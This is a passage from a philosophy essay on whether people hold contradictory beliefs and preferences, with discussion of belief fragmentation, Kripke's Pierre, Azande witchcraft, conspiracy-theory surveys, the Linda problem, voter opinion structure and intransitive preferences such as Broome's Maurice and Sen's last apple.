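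Even when we know what each fragment contains, we have to decide how to combine them. Lewis counted a sentence as true according to his beliefs if any one fragment contained it, which made those beliefs inconsistent. He granted that we could instead count only what every fragment contains. By that count, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel, but neither direction counts as something he believed. But this second count leaves out things a person would plainly affirm. Whichever count we use, the two fragments still disagree about Princeton.

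### What is the evidence for separate stores?

People often fail to use information that they have. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, tells a true story about the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who left her wallet behind when she went to a conference, borrowed money from a friend, and then looked for her wallet to put it in. Such lapses show that beliefs aren't all available for every purpose. But a single store that is hard to search would produce the same lapses, so they don't establish that beliefs are kept in separate stores.

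Bendaña and Mandelbaum look for more direct evidence in experiments. They argue against the idea of a "web of belief", a single database in which nothing appears twice and a change to any belief makes all the others adjust to stay consistent with it.

In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read thirteen messages about a fictional warehouse fire. The fifth message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire started, and the sixth withdrew this claim. After a ten-minute distraction, participants answered questions about the fire. Of those who had seen the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or the gas. One blamed the toxic fumes on "burning paint". They had noticed the correction, since over 90% of those who received it right after the claim recalled it when asked.

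Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original claim and the correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. Their conclusion assumes that anything someone relies on in a non-hypothetical inference is a belief. But one of the questions was about "the possible cause" of the fumes, so a participant could offer paint as a guess without believing that there had been any.

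In another experiment, people guessed what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later guessed again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, especially if three weeks had passed between them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different fragments with different errors. This is weak evidence, though, because averaging would also cancel part of the error if both guesses came from a single store with some random error added each time.

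A memory experiment by Hupbach and colleagues is harder to explain with a single store that updates all at once. Participants memorised a list of twenty everyday objects shown in a blue basket, and later learned a second list of objects laid out on a table. Before the second list, the experimenters reminded some participants of the first and took them back to the original room. When asked to recall the first list, these participants mistakenly included many objects from the second, but they didn't make the opposite mistake. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that the reminder reopened the fragment that held the first list, and the new objects went into it. The experiment supports the idea that people file memories by setting, though it didn't test whether they keep contradictory beliefs in different files.

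Together these results count against the web of belief, but they don't show that a mind has two stores rather than one it can only partly search. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between these possibilities, because they define a store partly by which information a person can reach together. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell whether a person failed to find information because the search was bad or because the information was badly organised.

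On their definition, we can test for fragments by checking which beliefs change together. Suppose that in an ethics class, Ruth gives up her rule against lying because she decides that kind lies are harmless. If she still insists on the rule as firmly as ever when we later ask her at home with her children, that would suggest that the class changed one body of belief but not another. If she makes an exception for kind lies wherever we ask her, we have no reason to think her beliefs are fragmented.

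Without some limit on fragments, a theorist could fit any behaviour by inventing a new fragment for each thing a person does. The theory would then list the person's actions in complicated language without explaining them. Egan treats the choice of a limit as an open and urgent question, and mentions two candidates. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require fragments to correspond to how the mind stores information. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo instead use general constraints on interpretation to decide which fragments to ascribe.

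### When someone half believes

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break when it falls. According to dispositionalists, to believe that the shop is open is to have a cluster of dispositions, such as tendencies to say so when asked, to set off with a shopping bag, and to feel surprised if the door is locked. People sometimes have only part of such a cluster, which Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between belief. When someone's dispositions are mixed enough, it is neither simply true that they believe the proposition nor simply true that they don't, and it is most accurate to describe how they are disposed to act, speak and feel.

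In the imagined record of her life, Ruth squirmed about as often as she shrugged. A dispositionalist can therefore deny that she simply believes the rule. Her accuser can show a contradiction only if she believes the rule, the classification and the verdict, so on this view his charge fails. Her defender's claim that she believes a looser rule also fails, because that isn't simply true either.

Egan wonders how much Schwitzgebel's account differs from fragmentation, since on either view a full description of a person has to include what they are disposed to do in different circumstances.

 

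The two accounts differ over a case like Lewis's. He was confident every time he pointed to what he took to be north, and where he stood predicted which way he would point. Calling him in between about the direction of the railway would be accurate, but it would leave out that pattern, which his two maps explain. If nothing about the setting predicts when Ruth squirms, there is no such pattern to explain, and ascribing fragments to her adds nothing to a description of her dispositions.

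### Pierre's two cities

Saul Kripke invented a man who seems to contradict himself without having reasoned badly. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and comes to say, sincerely, "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. There he comes to say, just as sincerely, "London is not pretty". He still stands by what he said in French, because he thinks Londres and London are different cities.

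The puzzle assumes only that people believe what they sincerely and reflectively assent to, and that a translation of a true sentence is also true. The handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* calls the second assumption the translation principle. It follows that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. Yet he might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. He just doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

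Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, notes that the puzzle doesn't even require translation, as Kripke's Paderewski example illustrates. A man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and doesn't realise that they are the same person. He says in English that Paderewski had musical talent and, thinking of the politician, that Paderewski had none.

A representationalist can say that Pierre has two mental names for one city and stores "LONDRES is pretty" and "LONDON is not pretty", which are consistent in form. If each name simply stands for the city, their contents conflict, as they did with Twain and Clemens. So representationalists can agree about everything in Pierre's head and still disagree about whether he contradicts himself.

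Fragmentation fits Pierre badly, because a single map showing Londres and London as two cities can hold all his beliefs. Lewis changed his beliefs as soon as he put his two maps together, but Pierre can praise Londres and complain about London in one conversation without feeling that he has to give up either belief.

In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) describes a world that would match that map. In this world, the people of Bristol beautify their city and rename it after Sir Ogdred Londer, and the French call it "Londres". London falls into decay, and Pierre ends up there. His experiences are the same as in Kripke's story. If we persuaded him that this was the real world, he might be surprised to have been right about everything, but nothing else about it would surprise him. So his beliefs can all be true together.

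But London is ugly in that world, so if Pierre believed the proposition that London is pretty, that world would not match his beliefs. Lewis concludes that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is a true report, even though the words after "that" don't express the exact proposition he believes. The same is true of the report that he believes London is not pretty. The beliefs behind the two reports are consistent, even though the reports look contradictory. This removes one source of the puzzle but doesn't solve it, because Lewis doesn't claim to explain how such reports work.

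Lewis's argument assumes that the content of a belief is in the believer's head. If content also depends on which city the believer is connected to, Pierre's beliefs may well contradict each other. But then his skill in logic is no reason to expect him to notice the contradiction, because part of what makes his beliefs contradictory lies outside his head.

A dispositionalist would find Pierre's dispositions mixed. Pierre would urge a friend in Paris to visit Londres, but he would never take a visitor sightseeing in his own London neighbourhood. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is therefore neither simply true nor simply false, though we can predict him well once we know which name he has in mind. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing to him either the belief that London is pretty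 or the belief that it is not. Graeme Forbes, in an abstract reproduced by The Logic Museum, argues that the puzzle concerns only the problems others have in reporting a confused person's beliefs.

Ruth already has everything she needs to see the conflict in her beliefs, whereas Pierre would have to learn that Londres is London before he could see any in his. If she does hold the three beliefs, we can't explain the contradiction away as a product of how we report them.

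### What gives a stored item its content?

One objection to representationalism is that shapes in a brain, like ticks on a questionnaire, don't contradict each other until they mean something. If it takes an interpreter to say what they mean, then whether they contradict each other still depends on interpretation, as it does for Davidson.

One reply is that causes settle what the shapes mean. On this account, a mental symbol means "heron" because herons cause people to use it. But plastic herons cause people to use it too, so the symbol might seem to cover them as well. Fodor answered that plastic herons set off the symbol only because real ones do, whereas real herons would still set it off if plastic ones never fooled anybody. This difference makes applying the symbol to a plastic heron an error, without an interpreter having to choose the simpler reading.

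Causes of this kind help less with "not", since "not" doesn't refer to a thing that could cause anything. Representationalists can instead appeal to function and say that a symbol means "not" because of what it does to the representations that contain it, such as making the mind revise its beliefs whenever it finds a representation alongside its negation. This resembles Quine's test for "not", except that it relies on processes inside the head instead of on assent and dissent.

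The functional reply implies that if a mind regularly kept P and not-P side by side and nothing happened, its symbol would fail the test for meaning "not", and we would have no reason to say that the mind stored a contradiction. Storing beliefs in separate fragments could avoid this problem. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that a contradiction within one fragment triggers revision, while a contradiction between two fragments need not. The symbol can then get its meaning from what it does inside each fragment, even when the two fragments disagree.

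Davidson's followers may say that this still requires charity, because a symbol has to do its job properly most of the time. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that a part of the mind could be far too irrational to satisfy charity and still be a genuine part of someone's mental life. His example is Freud's id, the part of the personality that seeks to fulfil wishes. The argument requires only that such a thing be scientifically possible, not that Freud was right. An interpretationist will reply that states so disorderly aren't beliefs, so the example won't persuade anyone who already accepts Davidson's view.

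For Ruth, the question is whether her mental symbol for lying applies to kind untruths. If the symbol sometimes comes to mind when she hears one and sometimes doesn't, a causal theorist has to work out which of these responses are mistakes. The theorist interprets her responses as a doctor interprets an X-ray, to find out what is already there. But the causal facts might not determine which responses are mistakes, and then representationalists would have to accept, as Quine did, that there is no fact of the matter about what she means.

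### Is the contradiction relative?

Representationalists can answer that whether someone's beliefs contradict each other doesn't depend on an interpreter, if causes and functions fix the contents of those beliefs without one. But they first have to specify whether they mean a contradiction in form or in content, since Pierre's beliefs may contradict each other in content but not in form.

Fragmentationists can give either answer, depending on what they think fragments are. If fragments correspond to how a mind stores information, a disagreement between them is as independent of interpreters as the storage is. If constraints on interpretation determine what fragments a person has, then, as before, the contradiction is real only if every admissible interpretation divides Ruth's beliefs into fragments that disagree.

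For dispositionalists, Ruth's tendencies to squirm and shrug are facts about her that don't depend on an interpreter. But it may be up to us how much of the cluster a person must have before we say she believes something. A strict judge might credit Ruth with no settled belief about lying, while a lenient one might credit her with all three beliefs and find a contradiction. The two judges could agree about everything she would ever do or feel, and disagree only about when to use the word "believes".

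## When people have been charged with contradiction, did the charge survive a second look?

Ruth is invented, so nobody can find out what she meant by "always". But researchers have accused real people of contradicting themselves, and others have re-examined the evidence. Four especially well-known disputes concern witchcraft among the Azande, conspiracy theories, a puzzle about a bank teller, and the opinions of ordinary voters. In each, the accuser and the defender interpret the same words or answers differently, but their interpretations usually predict different behaviour elsewhere, so researchers can often test the charge.

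### Witches in the family

In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard published a book about the witchcraft beliefs of the Azande, a people of north-central Africa. He wrote that the Azande saw nothing miraculous in witchcraft. They blamed it for bad hunts and other misfortunes, and a Zande man would have been as surprised to go a day without encountering it as an English reader would be to encounter it.

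The Azande believed that witches have a special substance in their bodies, which a post-mortem can reveal, and that children inherit it from the parent of their own sex. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the argument that is supposed to get them into trouble:

- all witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance;
- the same-sex children of a witch always inherit it;
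- a clan is a group of people related through the male line;
- man A, of clan C, is a witch;
- so every man in clan C is a witch.

The Azande seemed to accept the first four claims but rejected the fifth. Evans-Pritchard reported that they "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". He thought they didn't perceive the contradiction as Europeans do, because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and nothing in their daily lives made them confront it.

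The argument has a gap. The second claim implies that a witch's sons and grandsons are witches, but not that his father, brothers or cousins are. To conclude that the whole clan are witches, we also have to assume that a man can get the substance only from his father. Then A's must have come from a common ancestor, who also passed it on to everyone else in the clan. The Azande may well have believed this, but anyone who charges them with contradiction needs to show that they did.

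Even if they did, it is hard to conclude that they couldn't reason. French points out that they managed well in the rest of their lives, and that Evans-Pritchard found most of their talk plain common sense. He could easily use their ideas about witchcraft as they did, because the ideas followed from one another in an orderly way. Lucien Lévy-Bruhl eventually gave up his own idea of "prelogical" peoples, which Quine criticised. According to Lukes's *Some problems about rationality* (1967), he ended up thinking that people everywhere share the same basic logic.

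The philosopher Peter Winch argued in 1964 that the mistake was the European's. Lukes quotes him describing the European as "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". Winch thought that Zande ideas about witchcraft were part of a way of living with misfortune and the resentment it causes, not a theory of how the world works, so treating them as scientific hypotheses was a category mistake. But according to Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch also held that we can understand another society's standards only if they include some demand for consistency, and that we have to look at its way of life to learn what counts as consistent.

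Winch's warning is fair, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. The Azande weren't building a theory, and Ruth isn't building a theory of lying either. But if the Azande believed all the propositions in question, those propositions were inconsistent whatever the Azande used them for. The Azande also saw the sense of the argument, which they could hardly have done if it had been so foreign to the way they used the words.

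Sometimes a closer look at the context dissolves a contradiction. The Nuer, whom Evans-Pritchard also studied, say that a twin is a bird. He found that they don't mean this in the ordinary sense. They associate both twins and birds with Spirit, so they use the bird to symbolize a twin's relation to God. Bororo men in Brazil say that they are red macaws. French reports that the anthropologist Crocker went back and learned that only the men say this, that women keep macaws as pets, and that the men depend on the women in important ways. Crocker concluded that the men were making an ironic comparison. A symbolic reading doesn't suit the Zande argument, though, because the Azande opened corpses to look for the witchcraft substance.

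### Do the Azande use a different logic?

The sociologist David Bloor proposed that the Azande have their own logic. He thought that people can reason logically in incompatible ways, and that there are no culture-independent rules for choosing between them. Jennings, in *Zande Logic and Western Logic*, agrees that Zande logic is different, and argues that the contradiction in Zande beliefs appears only when someone applies Western logic to them.

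French objects that the people who make this proposal never specify which logic the Azande use. Without that, it is hard to see how anything the Azande did could count against the proposal. If they reject a conclusion, we can credit them with a logic in which it doesn't follow, and if they accept the next one, we can adjust the logic again.

David Cooper proposed a three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or indeterminate, and argued that the Azande treated the claim about inheritance as indeterminate because nobody could test it. If one premise is indeterminate, they don't have to accept the conclusion. He took their lack of interest in the contradiction as support for this account.

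M. H. Salmon objected that in Cooper's logic, the statement "All Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" can be indeterminate only if both halves are. But the Azande thought the second half was true, because their post-mortems had shown it. French accepts that this rules out Cooper's logic, though it leaves many other logics available.

Salmon's own explanation, which Timm Triplett also defends in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988), needs no special logic. When several premises lead to a conclusion that someone knows to be false, the sensible response is to reject one of them. Some Azande did this by saying that a man's witchcraft substance might stay "cool" and do nothing, or that only a witch's very close relatives inherit it. Triplett calls this reasoning "impeccably Aristotelian".

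Jennings replies that these were the reactions of individuals and not part of established Zande belief. A Zande who tells an anthropologist that only close relatives inherit witchcraft may be repairing a contradiction the anthropologist has just shown him. Ruth may be doing the same if she says she only meant most lies.

Some evidence in this case predates the repair. Evans-Pritchard wrote that, in practice, the Azande regarded only a known witch's close paternal kin as witches, and that they extended the accusation to the whole clan only in theory. So the restriction already affected whom they suspected, which favours Triplett. A Zande who also sincerely held the unrestricted theory would still have inconsistent beliefs. But the argument about the clan, which made the Azande famous among philosophers, looks like weak evidence that their beliefs were inconsistent.

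### What the Azande did about contradictions

Jennings makes another suggestion that is easier to check. He thinks contradictions are unacceptable because they cause practical problems. If someone tells us that it is raining and not raining, we can't both take an umbrella and leave it at home. If Jennings is right, the Azande should object to a contradiction when it would stop them from acting, and be much less bothered by one that doesn't affect what they do.

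The Azande checked their main oracle for contradictions, which they would have had no reason to do if they saw nothing wrong with contradictions. To find out whether witchcraft had caused a misfortune, a Zande gave poison to a chicken and took its survival or death as the answer. The verdict stood only if a test on a second chicken had the opposite result. If both chickens died or both survived, the two answers contradicted each other, and the Azande threw out the verdict and tested again.

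The Azande did not conclude that the oracle was unreliable. French explains that they dealt with each failure separately, often by appealing to other beliefs about magic or witches, and that the privacy of the consultations helped to keep the failures apart. Evans-Pritchard thought the contradictions became glaring only when an anthropologist recorded them side by side in a book. In ordinary life, he wrote, Zande beliefs "do not function as a whole but in bits", much like Lewis's two maps of Princeton.

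A Zande belief about revenge is harder to defend than the one about clans. The Azande held that witchcraft was behind every death, and that a dead man's family had to avenge him. Under British rule, they could do this only by magic. Suppose X dies, and his family uses magic to kill Y, the witch they hold responsible. Y's family also blames his death on witchcraft, so they avenge it on Z. X's family believes their magic killed Y, while Y's family believes Z's witchcraft did, and the same conflict will arise over Z's death.

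Most Azande never had to face this, because families kept the names of their victims secret. If X's family heard that Y's family had stopped mourning, as if Y had been avenged, X's family assumed that Y's family was only pretending. So each family's beliefs could be consistent, even though one family's account of a death conflicted with another's. An outsider who combined all the accounts into "what the Azande believe" would get a contradiction that perhaps no single Zande believed.

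The princes, however, knew about every death in their provinces. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura how he could accept that the same death was due to both magic and witchcraft, the prince smiled and admitted that all was not well with the present system. Some other princes said that they didn't allow revenge for a man who had died by magic, but Evans-Pritchard thought they were lying.

If any Zande in the book held contradictory beliefs, it was Gangura. Even he may not have believed both sides of the contradiction, since a ruler can keep running a system he no longer quite believes in. French remarks that the princes had little reason to look for a more consistent system, because this one served their purposes.

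Ernest Gellner worried that anthropologists would miss things like this. In a passage Lukes quotes, he warns that unlimited charity may lead them to think they have discovered that no society holds absurd beliefs, when their method ruled out any other result. They would then also overlook what he called "the social role of absurdity". In Gangura's province, for example, an anthropologist determined to find a consistent meaning for everything would have had no reason to ask the prince an awkward question, and would have learned less about how the princes ruled.

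On some readings, the inconsistency remains. French, Newton da Costa and Otávio Bueno suggested in 1998 that Zande logic might be paraconsistent, like the logics that dialetheists use. In 2011 French preferred the view that the Azande accepted their beliefs about witchcraft as partly true, without a complete idea of what they meant. Many of us believe in electricity in the same way. We are sure that it exists but have to guess how it works, and we would send anyone with further questions to a physicist. The Azande admitted that they didn't fully understand witchcraft, and told Evans-Pritchard that an older man or a witchdoctor might know more.

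French's account explains why the Azande could tolerate unresolved questions. It is less convincing about the clan argument, because the doubts Evans-Pritchard recorded were mainly about how witchcraft kills people. The Azande thought they could find out by looking whether a particular dead man had been a witch.

All these writers depend heavily on Evans-Pritchard's account, and French admits that he is analysing Zande beliefs as Evans-Pritchard organised them. Rereading the book many years later, Geschiere was surprised by how orderly it made witchcraft seem, since more recent studies emphasise uncertainty and disorder. He observes that anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's time wanted to show, against Western prejudice, that other cultures had their own coherence. If that aim affected what Evans-Pritchard wrote down, the Azande may have been less consistent than Triplett thinks, and also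 less committed to the neat principles that the charge of contradiction depends on.

### Diana, dead and alive

Conspiracy theories are a better test because researchers can still ask believers new questions. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton found that among 137 people, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her own death also believed more strongly that someone had murdered her. In a second group of 102 people, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also believed more strongly that he was still alive.

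Wood and colleagues attributed the correlation between the two bin Laden theories to a third belief, that the authorities were covering something up. Both theories were associated with that belief, and it accounted for the correlation once they controlled for it. Suspecting a cover-up is not contradictory, and it makes each theory look more credible to someone who hasn't settled on either. But the correlation soon became a standard example of how irrational conspiracy theorists are, and other researchers cited it as evidence of "doublethink".

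The correlation doesn't show that anyone believed both theories. Suppose ten people rate each theory from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". Eight rate both theories 1, and the other two rate both 2. The correlation is then perfect, although nobody believes that Diana was murdered or that she faked her death. All ten may think she died in a car accident.

Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether the correlation between beliefs in rival conspiracy theories comes from people who disbelieve both. They ran four studies with 7,641 people in total and 28 pairs of theories, and also asked participants whether they believed the official story. If believing one theory makes people more likely to believe its rival, the correlation should appear among those who reject the official story. If it comes from people who disbelieve both theories,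 it should appear among those who accept the official story.

Among people who accepted the official story, the correlation was positive for all 28 pairs. Among people who rejected it, the results were very different:

| Study | Whole sample | Positive | Negative | No significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, United Kingdom | 796 | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 5 pairs |
| 2, Netherlands | 5,261 | 3 pairs | 1 pair | none |
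| 3, United States | 796 | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 2 pairs |
| 4, United States | 788 | none | 6 pairs | 2 pairs |

In the first study, the only positive correlation was weak (0.17) and concerned a supposed plot to keep a cure for cancer from the public. The correlation between the rival theories that Hitler escaped to Argentina and that the Russians killed him was −0.64. As a group, people who rejected the official account of Diana's death clearly favored the theory that the government had killed her (average rating 3.68) over the theory that she had faked her death (1.31).

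The Dutch study is the best evidence for the original charge. Participants could also answer that they were unsure about the official story. Among those who rejected it, believing that climate change is real but not caused by humans correlated positively (0.33) with believing that it isn't happening. The correlations for Covid-19 and the 9/11 attacks were also positive but much weaker, at 0.11. Hitler was again an exception, at −0.35. Van Prooijen and colleagues call this evidence ambiguous, which seems right. This was by far their largest study, so the different results in the others aren't a good reason to ignore it.

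But some of the pairs are not strictly contradictory. Someone could believe that drug companies are hiding a cure for one kind of cancer and obstructing research on another. The clearest contradictions required a person to be both dead and alive. For those pairs, the positive correlation never appeared among people who rejected the official story. When van Prooijen and colleagues combined all four studies, the average correlation among these people was −0.25 for the dead-or-alive pairs and about zero for the rest. Among people who believed the official story, the average across all the pairs was 0.43.

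In the first three studies, participants gave their views on the official story before rating the conspiracy theories, which might have affected their ratings. In the fourth study, they rated the theories first, and no pair of theories was positively correlated among those who rejected the official story.

We also can't infer from the negative correlations that conspiracy theorists notice contradictions and avoid them. People usually reject an official story because they believe some alternative to it. So in a group selected for rejecting it, someone who rates one theory low will tend to rate the other high, even if they have never compared the two. But the studies do show that the positive correlation found by Wood and colleagues was poor evidence that conspiracy theorists accept contradictions.

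The best evidence would be a count of the people who agree with both theories. Van Prooijen and colleagues found a few in their own data, and they accept, citing Petrović and Žeželj (2022), that such people exist. The charge of contradiction has failed against conspiracy theorists in general, but it may still be true of these people.

Even then, we would have to ask what they meant by agreeing. Suppose a man thinks there is a 40% chance that Diana was murdered, a 40% chance that she faked her death, and a 20% chance that the official story is true. If he ticks "agree" for any theory he finds more likely than the official one, he will agree with both, and his beliefs will be coherent. But someone who ticks "agree" only for theories he thinks are more likely true than not, and still agrees with both, has given each more than 50%, which adds up to more than 100%. An interviewer could tell these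 two people apart by asking them to divide 100 points among the possible explanations.

### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) charged people with contradictory judgments of probability, using a fictional woman called Linda. Her description makes her sound like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. People are asked directly which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Many are tempted by the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. If T means that Linda is a bank teller and F that she is a feminist, then P(T ∧ F) ≤ P(T).

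Whether the charge holds depends on what people think the question means. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) noted that "probable" in ordinary English doesn't always refer to mathematical probability. It can also describe a story that is plausible or coherent. "Feminist bank teller" could easily be the more plausible description of Linda, and someone who says so hasn't broken any rule of probability.

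People could also naturally read the option "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", because it appears beside "bank teller and feminist". Suppose that out of 100 women like Linda, five are bank tellers, and four of those five are feminists. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is then 5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. But the probability that she is a bank teller and not a feminist is only 1%, so on this reading "bank teller and feminist" is the correct answer.

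Both explanations make predictions, and Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson (2004) used experiments to address the issue. An experimenter can rule out the second misunderstanding by including "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, since people then have no reason to read "bank teller" that way. To avoid the word "probable", an experimenter can offer a bet. A bet that Linda is a bank teller wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" wins, and in some other cases as well. If people are only misreading the question, they should stop making the mistake once the question is clear. If someone understands the options and still prefers the bet on "feminist bank teller" for the same prize, it is much harder to find a reading on which they are right.

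Even this person doesn't necessarily have contradictory beliefs. They have ranked two possibilities in the wrong order, violating the principle that a part can't be more probable than the whole that contains it. To show that they are inconsistent by their own standards, we could explain the principle and see whether they want to change their answer, just as we could show Ruth her three beliefs.

### Voters who don't fit the scale

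Philip Converse (1964) asked how well we can predict what someone thinks about one political issue from what they think about another, which he called "constraint". He argued that most of the public's opinions are only weakly constrained. Readers can easily take this to mean that ordinary voters contradict themselves.

A voter who wants generous welfare payments and strict limits on abortion hasn't contradicted herself, since both policies could be good, though she may be hard to place on a scale from left to right. To find a contradiction, a critic would have to attribute to her some further belief that rules out the combination, such as a general principle about what governments may do. Without that, he has shown only that she combines opinions he didn't expect to find together.

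Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg (2014) found that some voters who look disorganised on the left-right scale have opinions that are organised in a different way. Suppose 100 voters answer one question about the economy and one about morality. Twenty-five are conservative on both, 25 are liberal on both, 25 are conservative on the economy and liberal on morality, and 25 are the reverse. Among the 50 who lean the same way on both questions, we can predict a voter's second answer perfectly from the first, and the same is true among the 50 who don't. But across all 100 voters the correlation is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that there was no constraint.

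In the conspiracy studies, combining different kinds of people made some of them seem to believe contradictory things, while here it hides the fact that people's opinions are organised.

One objection is that researchers who sort voters after seeing their answers can always find some kind of order. Theorists face the same problem if they can invent a new fragment for everything a person does. Researchers can address this by sorting voters by some of their answers and then trying to predict the others. If a woman's views on welfare and abortion help predict her views on immigration, and the left-right scale doesn't, we have good reason to think her opinions were organised all along.

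## Are inconsistent preferences a fact about the person or about how options are described?

Critics accuse people of having preferences, as well as beliefs, that don't fit together. Such preferences are incoherent, though economists usually call them "inconsistent". Since preferences aren't true or false, critics need a principle about which ones fit together. The usual principle is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

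To apply this principle, we have to decide whether A is the same option each time it comes up. Philosophers use the term "individuation of options" for deciding which differences make two options distinct. Ruth's defender drew a similar distinction when he said that kind untruths are not lies, which removed the conflict her accuser had found. A defender can often do the same for someone whose preferences go round in a circle, by separating options that had been treated as one.

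### Three houses for rent

Davidson imagines someone choosing among three houses to rent. The large one costs $1,000 a month, the medium one $800 and the small one $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium one because the difference in rent is fairly small, and the medium to the small for the same reason. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because saving $400 a month outweighs the extra space.

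Davidson objects that people should choose an option only if they prefer no other available option to it. The tenant can't do that, because whichever house he picks, he prefers another. This doesn't trouble the tenant, who knows which house he would take from any pair and will take the large one if all three are available. When Davidson reminds him that he prefers the small house to the large one, he replies that he does so only when the third house isn't available.

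Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why it is irrational to change a preference between two things because a third is available. He relies on his view that nobody can opt out of the basic norms of rationality, so anyone who breaks the principles of decision theory is breaking their own principles.

But the tenant can agree that his preferences ought to be transitive and still deny that they form a circle. He might count the large house as a different option depending on whether the medium one is also available. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, because people who accept transitivity can disagree about how many options there are.

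### The money pump

The traditional argument against circular preferences is the money pump, the scheme Ludwig's penny-charging trader was running. If he charged a dollar a swap, he could move the tenant from the small house to the medium one, then to the large one and back to the small one, leaving the tenant three dollars poorer.

This works only if the tenant will pay for each swap, doesn't see where the swaps are leading, and treats each offer as a choice between two houses. If he thinks of all three as available, he will move to the large house and stay there. Davidson mentions a related argument in which a bookmaker offers such a person a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. He remarks that this argument depends on many questionable assumptions.

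*Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, proposes a test that doesn't require a trader. Roughly, someone's choices are irrational if a series of decisions could lead them to an outcome they wouldn't have chosen if offered all the series' possible outcomes at once. Suppose the tenant must either take the medium house now or give it up and choose between the small and large houses tomorrow. He foresees that he would choose the small house tomorrow, and he prefers the medium one to that, so he takes the medium one now. But if he had chosen from all three at once, he would have taken the large house. So he seems to fail the test even though he foresaw every step.

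He could still reply that the outcomes differ, perhaps because a medium house that saves him from a decision tomorrow is worth more to him than one in an ordinary list of three. His reaction gives us some evidence. If he is annoyed to find himself in the medium house, or back in the small one and three dollars poorer, he has probably lost something by his own standards. If he says he enjoyed the moves and would gladly pay for them again, the trader sold him something he wanted.

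### Maurice stays at home

John Broome, a philosopher who has written about rationality and value, invented the best-known case of this kind. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets it out. Maurice is choosing a holiday. If he can either go to Rome or stay at home, he stays at home. If he can go to Rome or go mountaineering, he goes to Rome. But if he can go mountaineering or stay at home, he goes mountaineering. With ">" for "he prefers", his preferences are:

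home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Maurice explains that he doesn't want to look like a coward, which he would if he turned down the mountains and stayed at home. Turning down Rome has no such drawback. So we can distinguish two ways of staying at home:

home after refusing Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after refusing the mountains

Maurice's preferences now form a ranking instead of a circle. He makes the same three choices as before, and only our description of what he is choosing has changed.

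The new description isn't just a trick, because it gives us something to check. If Maurice is worried about looking like a coward, he should be more willing to stay at home when nobody will ever find out about the mountaineering invitation. If he goes mountaineering just as readily in secret, he was wrong about his motive or made it up. (He might mind *being* a coward, but then that is the explanation he should have given, and we would look for different evidence.)

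### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen goes further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that the idea of choices being consistent among themselves is "essentially confused". On his view, we can't say whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes one of Amartya Sen's examples. A dinner guest can take the last apple from the fruit basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. This violates a standard condition on choice, that someone who would pick an item from a larger selection should also pick it from a smaller selection that still includes it. But there is nothing wrong with the guest, who would like an apple but doesn't want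 to take the last one.

If the guest had been trying to get as much fruit as possible, the same two choices would have been a mistake. "It is raining" and "It is not raining" can't both be true whatever the speaker wants, but taking nothing from one basket conflicts with taking an apple from another only if we assume something about the guest's aim. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find incoherence by recording choices alone.

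In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home, because he would have learned from the offer that people take cocaine in the house. Almost anyone would agree that having tea there is a different option from having tea in a house he presumes to be free of cocaine, even though the tea is the same.

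Davidson's tenant could use a similar defence if he learned something about the other two houses from the medium one. If he doesn't know the area, for example, he might conclude from a third advertisement that $1,000 is a normal rent for a large house and not a swindle. But he said only that he prefers the large house when the medium one is available, which repeats his pattern of choices without explaining it.

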